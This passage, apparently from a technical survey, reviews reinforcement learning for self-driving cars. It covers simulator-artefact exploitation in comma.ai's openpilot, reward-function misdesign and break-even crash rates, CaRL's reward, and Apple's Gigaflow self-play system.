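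The problem still exists in 2026. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based policy from KAIST in Korea that chooses among 8,192 possible paths. Lim and colleagues trained it first by imitation and then with PPO, adding a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. The scores that guide its choice cover collisions, staying on the road, progress and similarity to human driving, but not the state of traffic lights, so they warn that it can drive through a red light. The human drivers it imitates do stop at red lights, but imitation is apparently not enough to rule this out.

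### CIMRL: choosing among imitated motions

Lu and colleagues suggested that future work enforce safety as an explicit constraint. Nuro, another developer of self-driving cars, took this approach in *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024). In Nuro's system, a network trained by imitation proposes several paths for the car, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose among them. The system doesn't add an imitation term to the reinforcement-learning objective.

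CIMRL has one critic for the task, mainly making progress, and another for risk. If at least one path has an estimated risk below a threshold, the policy chooses among the paths below it. Otherwise, a separate recovery policy takes over and aims for the least risky path. This prevents the policy from accepting a high risk in return for a lot of progress, as it could if progress and risk were combined in a weighted sum. The method works only as well as the risk estimate, which also comes from a trained network.

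In the Waymax simulator, always taking the most probable imitated path led to collisions in 41.3% of scenes. CIMRL reduced this to 16.8%, but the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 14.2% to 21.7%. Booher and colleagues blame the imitation network for the high rate of violations. They say that errors in the car's heading build up and rotate the proposed goals off the road, and that the policy can't recover when all the paths it can choose from are bad.

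They also tested CIMRL on Nuro's own set of 30,000 difficult scenes. Its collision rate was 82 and its rate of getting stuck was 55, both apparently relative to a cloned policy set at 100. Adding paths from hand-written rules cut the rate of getting stuck to 17 but raised the collision rate to 88. As in Waymo's experiment, the other road users didn't react.

### RAD: training in reconstructed scenes

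BC-SAC and CIMRL receive a description of the scene, not camera images. For a policy that drives from images, the simulator has to show what the cameras would see after the car leaves its recorded path. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, did this with 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene from many small coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. They reconstructed 4,305 risky scenes in dense traffic and used 3,968 for training and the rest for testing.

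They first trained the policy by imitation, then alternated PPO updates with further imitation updates. Their reward penalises collisions with moving and stationary objects, and straying too far from the human's path or heading. The path and heading penalties partly close the gap in Waymo's reward, because they discourage drifting into the next lane even when it is empty. They also discourage safe routes that the human did not take.

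The collision ratio depended heavily on the balance between the two kinds of update. It was 0.229 with imitation alone and 0.143 with reinforcement learning alone. Four reinforcement-learning updates per imitation update lowered it to 0.089, but eight raised it to 0.125. The best of the other imitation-trained policies in the test scored 0.270. Traffic was still replayed from logs, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

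### AlpaGym and the cost of rendering

NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, released in 2026, is an open-source framework that lets other developers do this kind of training. It takes a driving model trained on recordings, runs it in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator and updates it according to a reward. NVIDIA also announced a learned traffic model in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. The vehicles in this model react to the car, which removes the main limitation of log replay.

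The example reward in NVIDIA's guide adds 1 for each unit of progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road and 0.01 for each unit of distance from the recorded drive. Like Waymo's reward, it has no term for red lights, and its progress term rewards continuing to drive. NVIDIA presents this reward as a first version and advises developers to add terms for the failures they observe. The guide gives instructions for training and leaves developers to evaluate the trained model on their own scenes.

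Other projects provide some evidence. In AlpaSim, reinforcement learning reduced how often the model in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) left the road, from 24% to 12%.

Training on images still takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to render every step. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has yet demonstrated reinforcement learning for camera-based policies at the scale that superhuman driving would require. They instead train a teacher by reinforcement learning in a simulator without images. The camera-based policy then drives in AlpaSim, and the teacher shows it what to do in the situations it reaches, as the expert does in DAgger. In a controlled experiment without images, this method matched direct reinforcement learning with about a thousandth of the simulated interaction. In AlpaSim, it raised one model's overall score from 26.5% to 41.8%, but at-fault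 collisions also rose, from 10.2% to 23.4%.

Even ordinary turns are difficult for camera-based policies. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models in three simulators built from real drives, and the models completed only 36% of the turns on average. Training a lane-keeping model on human recordings, and then on corrections to its own driving, raised its completion rate on the AlpaSim turns from 19% to 76%. In this benchmark, too, a car can pass despite running a red light.

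## Policies that exploit errors in the simulator

In closed-loop training, the car can leave its recorded path, so the simulator must compute what the cameras would see from the new position and how the car would move. No simulator does this perfectly. If an error makes a good score easier to get, training can produce a policy that depends on the error, and that policy fails on a real road, where the error doesn't exist. Developers have run into this problem with both simulated images and simulated physics.

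### Moving the camera in a recorded video

The company comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that people add to ordinary cars. Its engineers first cloned a policy from recorded video and found that covariate shift made it drift off course, especially when they simulated steering lag and wind.

The policy needed practice in getting back to the human's path. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe two simulators that comma.ai built to provide it. The older one, a reprojective simulator, works with recorded video:

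1. The policy receives a video frame and outputs a path.
2. A controller turns the path into steering, and a simple physics model calculates where the car ends up.
3. The simulator alters the next recorded frame to look as if the camera were at that position.
4. Training compares the policy's next output with the path the human drove, as seen from the new position.

In 2021 the simulator warped each frame as if everything in it lay flat on the road. A later version estimates the distance to every point in the frame, redraws the points from the new viewpoint, and fills in the areas that the original camera could not see. If the simulator has moved the car half a metre to the left, the correct path leads half a metre back to the right. Policies trained this way recovered well from disturbances in the simulator, but the first ones did not recover on the road.

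### Reading the answer from the distortion

The altered frames contain visible errors (artefacts). The flat warp distorts everything above the road. The later version has errors in its distance estimates, in the filled-in areas, and in reflections and lighting, especially at night. According to the companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, some artefacts are correlated with the distance between the car's new position and its recorded one, which is also the distance the policy has to correct.

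Suppose the recorded driver was 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre, and the simulator moves the car another 50 centimetres to the left. A policy that locates the lane perfectly and aims for its centre plans to move 70 centimetres to the right. The human's path is only 50 centimetres away, so training counts this as a 20-centimetre error. A policy that estimates the shift from the distortion can get the 50 centimetres exactly right. This shortcut can therefore fit the training data better than locating the lane does, and comma.ai's engineers found that it was also much easier to learn.

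The policy learns to use distortion in the simulated frames as a sign that the car has drifted. Frames from a real road have no such distortion, so the policy drives as if the car were always on the ideal path and never corrects a drift, which is the failure the simulator was supposed to fix. A closed-loop test in the same simulator doesn't reveal the problem, because the distortion is present there too.

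comma.ai calls such policies cheaters. The shortcut is a form of causal confusion, like relying on the dashboard brake light, except that here the simulator adds the misleading cue.

### Hiding the distortion

One remedy was to keep the artefacts small by limiting how far the simulator may move the car, typically to less than 4 metres. Another was to prevent information about the distortion from reaching the part of the network that plans the path.

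For this, comma.ai first trained a vision network on unaltered recordings. The network compresses a frame $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, from which a second network predicts the human's path. A penalty limits how much information $z$ can contain. In its usual form, such training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{path}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{path}}$ is the error in the predicted path, $q(z \mid x)$ is the distribution of $z$ for that frame, and $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution that is the same for all frames. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero if $z$ contains no information about the frame. The network therefore keeps only information that improves the predicted path enough to outweigh the penalty. Sensitivity to warping does not help predict the path in unaltered recordings, so the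 penalty removes it. comma.ai found that without the penalty, one could still tell from $z$ how the simulator had warped a frame.

The engineers then froze the vision network and trained only the planning part in the simulator. They report that this policy recovered from deviations both in simulation and in real cars, and they released it as an option in 2021. The method depends on a good choice of $\beta$, because a low value lets the distortion through and a high one removes information that the policy needs to drive. In its 2026 release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai writes that improving the policy always risked bringing the cheating back, which limited the changes the company could make.

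The other cars in the reprojective simulator didn't react, as in log replay. The simulator could also show only small changes in speed, so the policies never learned to settle reliably at a reasonable speed on the highway.

### A learned simulator

The newer simulator is a world model, a neural network that generates the next video frame from the previous frames and the car's movement. The version in openpilot 0.11 has 2 billion parameters, and comma.ai trained it on about 42,000 hours of driving video.

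The world model also provides the policy's training target, through an extra output that predicts the path the car should take. Because this output is trained on human driving, it would normally have the same trouble recovering from errors as a cloned policy. Goff and colleagues solve this by also giving the world model frames from later in the recording, a technique they call future anchoring. If the car is half a metre too far left, the world model has to generate a drive that ends where the human's did, so it includes the recovery. The policy receives only past frames and learns to predict the world model's actions.

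In openpilot 0.10, released in August 2025, the world model provided the planned paths, but the images still came from the reprojective simulator. In version 0.11, the world model provides both. Because it now generates the images both on and off the recorded path, the policy can no longer use undistorted images to locate that path.

In comma.ai's tests on an empty highway, the new policy was better than earlier ones at reaching a suitable speed from different starting speeds. Users of the development version also came to prefer its learned speed control to openpilot's adaptive cruise control. This suggests the driving feels better, but usage figures don't measure safety.

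The release notes also claim that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator. They offer no test of this, and it may be wrong, because a policy needs to recognise only one revealing pattern to cheat, which may take a much smaller network than generating realistic video. Generated frames could contain such patterns. For example, the world model may turn a traffic light green because its input shows the car driving on later, so its images may contain other hints about the future that a real camera would not record.

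### Impossible speeds in curves

Errors in a simulator's physics can have a similar effect. In early self-play experiments, the cars that Sisask and colleagues trained in Tartu took sharp curves at speeds impossible in the real world. Their simulator didn't limit tyre grip, so a car could corner at any speed without sliding.

A car that drives at speed $v$ through a curve of radius $r$ needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. On a flat road, the tyres can provide at most $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. The highest possible speed is therefore

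$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r}.$$

With $\mu = 1$ and a radius of 20 metres, the car can take the curve at up to 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. At 100 km/h it would need almost four times as much grip. In a simulator without a friction limit, slowing down for the curve only delays the next reward.

Sisask and colleagues added a grip limit and drew $\mu$ at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle. The highest speed at which a car can hold the 20-metre curve is then between 42 and 57 km/h, depending on $\mu$. A car that goes faster follows a wider curve than the policy steered for. At 54 km/h and $\mu = 0.7$, for example, the tightest possible radius is 33 metres, which can easily take the car off the road. The limit applies to steering and braking together. A car with $\mu = 0.7$ that brakes at 4 metres per second squared has only enough grip left to take the curve at 38 km/h, so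 it has to do most of its braking before the curve.

The policy doesn't observe $\mu$, and at 50 km/h it would slide on the curve in nearly half of the vehicles, so it has to leave a margin. A penalty for fast cornering could also have slowed the cars down, but a policy can accept a penalty in return for arriving sooner, which it can't do with a physical limit.

### Hidden steering and acceleration gains

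A policy can also become too dependent on the simulator's simple physics. If 10 degrees of steering always turns the simulated car by the same amount, the policy can learn exactly which action completes a turn. The same action then turns a slightly different car too much or too little.

To prevent this, the Tartu simulator multiplies every steering command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and every acceleration command by another. A steering command of 10 degrees therefore produces an angle between 9 and 11 degrees. For a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, the turning radius can be from 14 to 17 metres, so the policy has to keep correcting the steering based on the car's position.

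These gains were crucial in CARLA, where the car responds to commands in a more complicated way. Without them, the policies steered too badly to make meaningful progress. CARLA's physics differs from the Tartu simulator's by more than a constant factor, so the policies apparently learned from the gains to correct their steering in general.

Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system that the Tartu team set out to reproduce, also varied how vehicles responded but gave the policy these values. When the gains are hidden, a policy with memory could in principle estimate them from how the car has responded so far. One of the two Tartu networks had memory. The other, a Transformer, received only the current state, yet it completed more of the standard CARLA test routes (84% against 56%). The networks differed in other ways too, but the result shows that a policy can complete most of the routes without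 estimating the gains.

### Self-play from simple images

The Tartu policies receive a list of objects, so they can't drive directly from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to train policies that can. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles and obstacles as blue boxes, lanes as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It runs at 50,000 agent steps per second on one graphics processor.

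Gigapixel avoids the distortion that comma.ai's policies exploited because it draws every view from the same shapes. The view from a shifted position is as clean as the view from the recorded path. But the images look nothing like real ones, so the policy has to adapt to real cameras afterwards.

Even with fast rendering, reinforcement learning from images would take too long for a large network. Rowe and colleagues therefore began with a small teacher that receives a list of objects, and trained it by self-play with PPO for 25 billion steps. They then used DAgger to train a student that receives images. In their version, self-play DAgger, the student drives all the vehicles, and training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

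$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, \tau_i\big)\right].$$

Here $S$ is a traffic situation that arises when the student controls all the vehicles, and $o_i$ is what vehicle $i$ observes in it. To get the target path $\tau_i$, the simulator copies the situation and lets the teacher drive all the vehicles in the copy for four seconds. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the student's planned path is from the teacher's. Each situation gives a training example for every vehicle, and Rowe and colleagues discard examples in which the teacher crashes or leaves the road.

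In a comparison that used a smaller network for both methods, self-play DAgger reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than self-play reinforcement learning from images.

### From blue boxes to real images

To adapt the student, Rowe and colleagues paired real camera images with Gigapixel drawings of the same moments. A frozen copy of the student received the drawing, and a second copy received the real image. Training changed only the image-processing part of the second copy, until its internal features and planned path matched those of the first. The planning part remained unchanged after self-play.

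Rowe and colleagues tested two versions of DrivoR, an existing camera-based planner. One version plans a single path, and the other proposes 64 and chooses among them. HUGSIM is a closed-loop test in real scenes reconstructed with 3D Gaussian splatting, as in RAD. NAVSIM-v2 scores planned paths without letting the policy respond to new images as it drives. Higher scores are better in both:

| Policy | HUGSIM, all scenes | HUGSIM, extreme scenes | NAVSIM-v2 |
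|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, cloned from humans | 20.7 | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| Single path, Gigapixel | 33.2 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| 64 paths, cloned from humans | 35.7 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
| 64 paths, cloned, with simulated recovery data | 38.1 | 25.8 | 54.7 |
| 64 paths, Gigapixel | 38.5 | 21.6 | 50.1 |

The Gigapixel policies mainly transferred their ability to recover. In NAVSIM-v2, they did worse than the corresponding cloned policies from recorded positions but better from shifted ones. The table also shows that simulated recovery data gave a cloned policy most of the same benefit.

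In the extreme HUGSIM scenes, other cars try to cause collisions. Rowe and colleagues found that the cloned policy with 64 paths often escaped these cars because it drove fast, while the Gigapixel policy gave way and got stuck, which is also a failure. Across all scenes, the cloned policy collided at 5.3 metres per second on average and the Gigapixel policy at 2.0, which is less dangerous.

In further tests of the single-path version, the HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 30.1 when the student controlled only one vehicle during DAgger, and to 18.6 when cloning replaced DAgger. Closed-loop correction therefore contributed much more than self-play, and part of the self-play gain may come from having more examples per step. The adaptation was just as important, since the score fell to 18.5 without the term that matches the internal features.

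### What randomising the simulator can remove

Randomising a simulator's parameters makes a policy less dependent on their exact values, as long as the designers know which ones to vary. comma.ai varies steering lag, the slope of the road and the response of the pedals, among other things, and considers this essential for real-world driving. In *openpilot 0.10.3*, it made these disturbances start at zero in each simulation. The world model required this, probably because it continues from real frames that show the car in its recorded position.

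The range of values also has to cover the conditions on the road. Tartu has icy winters, and on ice $\mu$ can be as low as 0.1, which reduces the highest speed in a 20-metre curve to 16 km/h. A policy trained only on values above 0.7 would probably enter the curve much too fast. Extending the range to 0.1 is not enough, because without a way to observe or estimate the grip, the policy would have to drive very slowly through every such curve or risk sliding on ice.

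Random variation doesn't remove a cue that always changes with the right answer. The comma.ai simulator already moved the car by varying amounts, but every shift changed the distortion and the required correction together. To break the link, the same distortion would also have to appear in frames that need no correction.

Varying a simulator's existing features also doesn't add missing ones. Gigapixel has no debris, unusual obstacles or weather, and its teacher can react to vehicles that the student's cameras can't see. The Tartu policies train with perfect information about nearby objects, even those behind walls, and Sisask and colleagues write that training must include hidden objects and detection errors before the policies can work on a real car. Randomizing the physics doesn't correct the reward function either, so it can't close the red-light loophole in the Tartu simulator.

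## Reward functions that score bad driving well

Even in a perfect simulator, reinforcement learning optimises only what the reward function measures. Most reward functions for driving are sums of terms for features such as speed, lane position and collisions, with weights that researchers choose by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked whether such sums rank drives the way people would, and found that most did not.

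They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the authors of the others. They then applied eight sanity checks:

- **Shaping:** does the reward include points for a way of driving, as opposed to its outcome?
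- **Preferences:** if people agree that one drive is better than another, does it score higher?
- **Risk:** how often can a car crash before staying parked would score higher?
- **Loopholes:** do trained policies have a bad habit that earns them reward?
- **Missing outcomes:** does the reward leave out something that matters, such as passenger comfort?
- **Double counting:** do two terms penalise the same damage?
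- **Trial and error:** did the designers adjust the reward until the policy drove well?
- **Incomplete description:** does the paper leave out part of the problem it set the policy?

Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning sign. All eight teams that explained their design process had used trial and error. Weights chosen this way suit one algorithm and one length of training, and may work badly when either changes.

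### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues compared the scores that ten reward functions give to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and to a car that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both scores for nine of the functions. Seven gave the crash a higher score, although one of these was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.

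The reward in the original CARLA experiment gives 1 point for each metre of progress. Knox and colleagues calculate that a safe one-kilometre trip earns 1,003 points, a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 501, and staying parked earns 0. The crash itself deducts only about 2 points, nearly all of them for leaving the lane. The crashed car misses out on the points for the second half of the trip, but it still scores far more than the parked car.

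### The break-even crash rate

The other two reward functions gave the parked car a higher score than the crash, but they could still favour driving with a high risk of crashing. Suppose a safe trip earns $G$, a crash costs $C$, and staying parked earns 0. If the car crashes with probability $p$, driving has the higher expected score whenever

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,C > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p < \frac{G}{G+C}.$$

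With a reward of $G = 10$ for a safe trip and a penalty of $C = 990$ for a crash, driving scores higher than not driving as long as fewer than 1% of trips end in a crash. At exactly 1%, there are 99 safe trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, the car drives 995 km per collision. Raising this break-even distance to 100,000 km would require a crash penalty about 10,000 times the reward for a safe trip.

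Many reward functions also subtract a little at every step to discourage dawdling, so a parked car ends up with a negative score. If that score is $P$, the condition becomes

$$p < \frac{G-P}{G+C}.$$

The worse the score for staying parked, the more crashes the reward tolerates.

One of the two reward functions comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner for crowded streets. A safe 40-metre drive scores −31, two minutes of standing still scores −120, and a crash at the planner's average speed scores about −2,342. Driving therefore scores higher on average than standing still as long as fewer than 3.8% of these drives end in a crash, or one collision per 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, but both the formula and their break-even rate match −2,342.) The other reward function, for turning at intersections, breaks even at a crash rate of 16.5%, or one collision per 0.11 km.

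For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the US crash rate per mile for drivers aged 16 and 17, the highest of any age group, from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths*, which covers 2014 and 2015. They multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. Even under the stricter of the two reward functions, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by parking. The ratios imply roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenagers and 75,000 km for sober ones.

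The comparison is a little unfair, because driving 40 metres in a crowd is more dangerous than driving 40 metres on an average road. But a crash on one in 26 short drives would be unacceptable anywhere.

Weak crash penalties have a practical purpose. At the start of training, a policy crashes on most drives, so under a realistic penalty it could quickly learn not to move.

### Reward shaping

A reward for reaching the destination comes only at the end of a drive, so it gives an untrained policy little information about which of its actions helped. Designers therefore often add points for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the centre of the lane. This is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed.

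Shaping goes wrong when the rewarded behaviour isn't the best thing to do. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one racing game, a reward for staying near the middle of the track kept the cars off the fastest line.

Another common mistake is to reward progress without deducting the same amount for going backwards, which lets an agent earn points by going round in circles. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a well-known case of circling in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the agent earned points for hitting targets. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) recounts how the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players.

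Knox and colleagues found no loophole this blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had noticed such behaviour and adjusted the reward.

There are safe ways to shape a reward. One, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999, gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the car moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

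For example, the potential could be minus the distance to the destination. With $\gamma = 1$, a car that drives 30 metres closer gains 30 points, and it loses them if it circles back. Over a whole drive, the intermediate potentials cancel out. If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, the total extra reward depends only on the starting point, so it can't change which policy is best. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had such a guarantee.

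### Standing still and ending the drive early

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, describe a policy that learned to wait at green lights. They were training Roach, a reinforcement-learning driver for CARLA from 2021. Its reward resembles an earlier one by Toromanoff and colleagues, which includes a term for driving at a target speed:

$$r_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|v_{\text{target}} - v|}{40}.$$

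At a red light the target speed is 0 km/h, so a stationary car earns the full 1 point per step. When the light turns green and the target rises to 30 km/h, the stationary car still earns 0.25. If the light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moves earns an average of 0.81 points per step with no risk of a crash. Perfect driving would earn 1, but a policy that has just started to learn is likely to crash first and lose all further reward.

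Many of the policies eventually learned not to wait at green lights. But Jaeger and colleagues found that trained policies still slowed down as they approached one, presumably because this made the light more likely to turn red before they reached it.

Waymo's BC-SAC reward has a similar weakness. Jaeger and colleagues point out that because it contains only penalties, a car that never moved would get a perfect score in traffic that reacts to it. The policy learned to drive because it also imitated humans and because the other cars in training replayed recorded movements without reacting to it, so they would hit it if it stood still.

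Designers often respond by penalising inactivity, but this can make crashing score better than waiting. Knox and colleagues examined one reward function that gives −3,711 points to a car that stands still until time runs out and +175 to a car that crashes halfway. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) subtracts 10 points if the car takes too long to make progress, and $1 + v$ points for a collision at $v$ metres per second. Counting only these two penalties, a car stuck behind an obstacle loses fewer points by hitting it at under 9 metres per second (32 km/h) than by waiting. This doesn't show that the trained policy hit obstacles, since it also received other rewards.

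Some reward functions still penalise slowness. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) penalises low speed and ends a drive after 10 seconds below a minimum speed.

### Why larger batches made PPO worse

PPO divides the driving experience it collects into mini-batches and updates the network once for each. Larger mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel, which makes training on much more data practical. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with Roach's summed reward and with their own simpler one, using two mini-batch sizes. The table shows the average driving score over five training runs. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and other violations.

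| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (summed terms) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the Roach policy got stuck in a local optimum, where any small change to the policy lowers its score. On many routes, the car didn't drive. A stationary car in the middle of its lane keeps its full score for position and heading and loses only speed points. If it starts to move before the policy has learned to steer, it loses position and heading points too. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but still couldn't steer.

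Jaeger and colleagues suggest that small mini-batches had helped by accident, because their noisier updates can push a policy out of a local optimum. They didn't test this hypothesis separately. The small mini-batch results also help explain why earlier researchers thought simple rewards were not enough for driving in traffic.

### How CaRL's reward works

CaRL's reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T.$$

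Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step $t$. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 if the car follows a certain rule and lower if it breaks the rule. $T$ is a final penalty of 1 point if the car collides or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a car completes 0.04% of its route in one step, which normally earns 0.04 points. If it is 4 km/h over the speed limit, it earns half of that. If it is also on course to hit something within the next second, it earns a quarter of the normal amount, or 0.01 points. It earns nothing in an oncoming lane, but it can still swerve there to avoid a crash and then continue.

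A stationary car also earns nothing, however well it is positioned, because its progress is zero. A car can earn at most 100 points over the whole route, so it can't collect unlimited reward by waiting or circling. Serious violations end the drive, so the car can't earn more. These include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, taking a wrong turn, and standing still for more than 90 seconds.

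The reward also leaves the choice of lane to the policy. Roach's training, by contrast, ended a drive if the car moved more than 3.5 metres from a lane that a route planner had chosen in advance. The car therefore had to change lanes at fixed points, even when another vehicle was in the way, and often caused a collision.

### Results in CARLA and nuPlan

With the new reward, Jaeger and colleagues could increase training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch to 16,384. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. The starting score was lower than the 38 in the table because they had since given the policy a wider but coarser view, which is harder to learn from. Training took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors.

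On the same CARLA routes, Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and Think2Drive, another reinforcement-learning planner, scored 7. Jaeger and colleagues had to rebuild Think2Drive from an incomplete description, so its score may be too low. PlanT, a planner trained by imitation, scored 62, close behind CaRL. PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written rules, scored highest at 73, but it receives details about the staged hazards that no real perception system could provide.

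CaRL had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles as Roach. CaRL's most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that ran a red light.

On nuPlan, CaRL beat the best purely imitation-trained planner, especially in traffic that reacts, but not the rule-based PDM-Closed. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
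| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, reward adapted to nuPlan's score | 93.9 | 93.1 |

The adapted version in the last row adds up terms for progress, speed, comfort and time to collision, with the weights from nuPlan's own score. It also trained for twice as long. A summed reward worked here because nuPlan's cars start at the speed of the human driver, so the policy can't avoid driving. In CARLA, where cars start from rest, early experiments with this reward gave worse results.

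### Is a simple reward safer?

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a reward should specify what to achieve and leave the policy to work out how. Their experiments support the claim that this helps a policy learn, but not that it makes the policy cautious. CaRL's CARLA reward fails Knox and colleagues' first comparison, because a car that crashes halfway along its route earns 50 points for progress and loses 1, while a parked car earns 0.

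After a crash, CaRL loses the reward for the rest of the route, but discounting makes this loss small. CaRL decides ten times per second with a discount factor of 0.99. On a one-kilometre training route, at its average test speed of 16.4 km/h, its future progress is worth about 4.6 points. A crash therefore reduces its return by about 5.6 points, and waiting for two seconds reduces it by 0.8. On progress alone, the policy would score higher by accepting a crash risk of up to 15% than by waiting.

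The rule about imminent collisions largely prevents this. In CARLA, breaking it halves the car's reward for the next 500 steps, so the car loses far more reward from a near miss than from a short wait. Much of CaRL's caution must therefore come from this additional rule.

The CARLA version of CaRL's reward has six conditions that end a drive and five factors that reduce the reward, while the summed reward in *SceneFactory* (2026) has ten terms. CaRL's reward combines its terms simply, but it doesn't have fewer of them. Jaeger and colleagues had to add a factor for distance from the lane centre, because without it the policy ignored lanes and used the whole road. This factor is also shaping, since it rewards a way of driving.

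They also had to add a survival bonus for nuPlan, where each drive lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Without the bonus, the policy drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. With it, a car can earn up to 60 points for surviving and 40 for progress. Standing still for the whole drive now earns 60 points, and crashing halfway earns about 50. This version therefore passes the comparison, but its break-even crash rate is still 79%.

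Knox and colleagues also question whether progress is the right thing to measure. A taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, but most passengers would prefer the second.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that shaping is useful until something better replaces it, but warns that it can leave a car crawling behind slower traffic. Gigaflow keeps the separate reward terms and randomly varies their weights between simulated cars. A longer list of rules doesn't guarantee good driving either. The Tartu policy, for example, drove around the red-light line.

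CaRL shows that a better way of combining reward terms can prevent a policy from getting stuck, but designers still have to decide how heavily to penalize a crash. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, 580,000 times the value of a $20 trip. A policy trained with such a large penalty from the start would probably learn to stay still, so Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the policy improves.

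## Gigaflow: self-play without human data

Apple's Gigaflow is the largest test so far of self-play without human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. The policy scored higher than the best specialised planners on three benchmarks.

### One network for all road users

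The policy trains on eight CARLA maps with 136 km of road in total. The researchers stretched, skewed and mirrored these maps to make 128 variants. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy trains on both.

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with 1 to 150 road users. The road users start at random places on the road, facing random directions, and each has a destination and up to three waypoints. Nobody scripts any scenarios, so every traffic jam or near miss results from the road users' own decisions.

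The same policy controls every road user. Each has a random length between 0.8 and 7 metres and a random width between 0.8 and 3 metres, which covers pedestrians up to fairly large vehicles. They all move by the same simplified car physics, so Gigaflow models a pedestrian as a tiny, very manoeuvrable car.

Every 0.3 seconds, the policy receives the state of the road user it controls, points along the nearby lanes and road edges, the stop lines and traffic lights, and the positions, sizes and velocities of up to 20 other road users, but not their destinations. It then chooses one of 12 actions, each of which combines a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

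The network is tiny by current standards. The policy has three million parameters, and training adjusts another three million in the critic, which isn't needed for driving.

### Skipping uneventful moments

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, whose estimate of how much better or worse an action turned out than expected is called the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$. Once the policy can drive, most moments are uneventful and the critic predicts them well, so their advantage is close to zero and they barely change the network. Gigaflow therefore keeps a moment only if

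$$|\hat{A}_t| \ge 0.01\,\bar{A}_{\max},$$

where $\bar{A}_{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest advantage, positive or negative, in each round of training. If that average is 3, for example, Gigaflow discards every moment with an advantage between −0.03 and 0.03. A car cruising along an empty road probably falls within this range, while a car that unexpectedly hits another one does not.

The filter removed about 80% of the moments and raised the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. It also improved the policy. In shorter experiments, the policy trained without it levelled off at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes, and in self-play it failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

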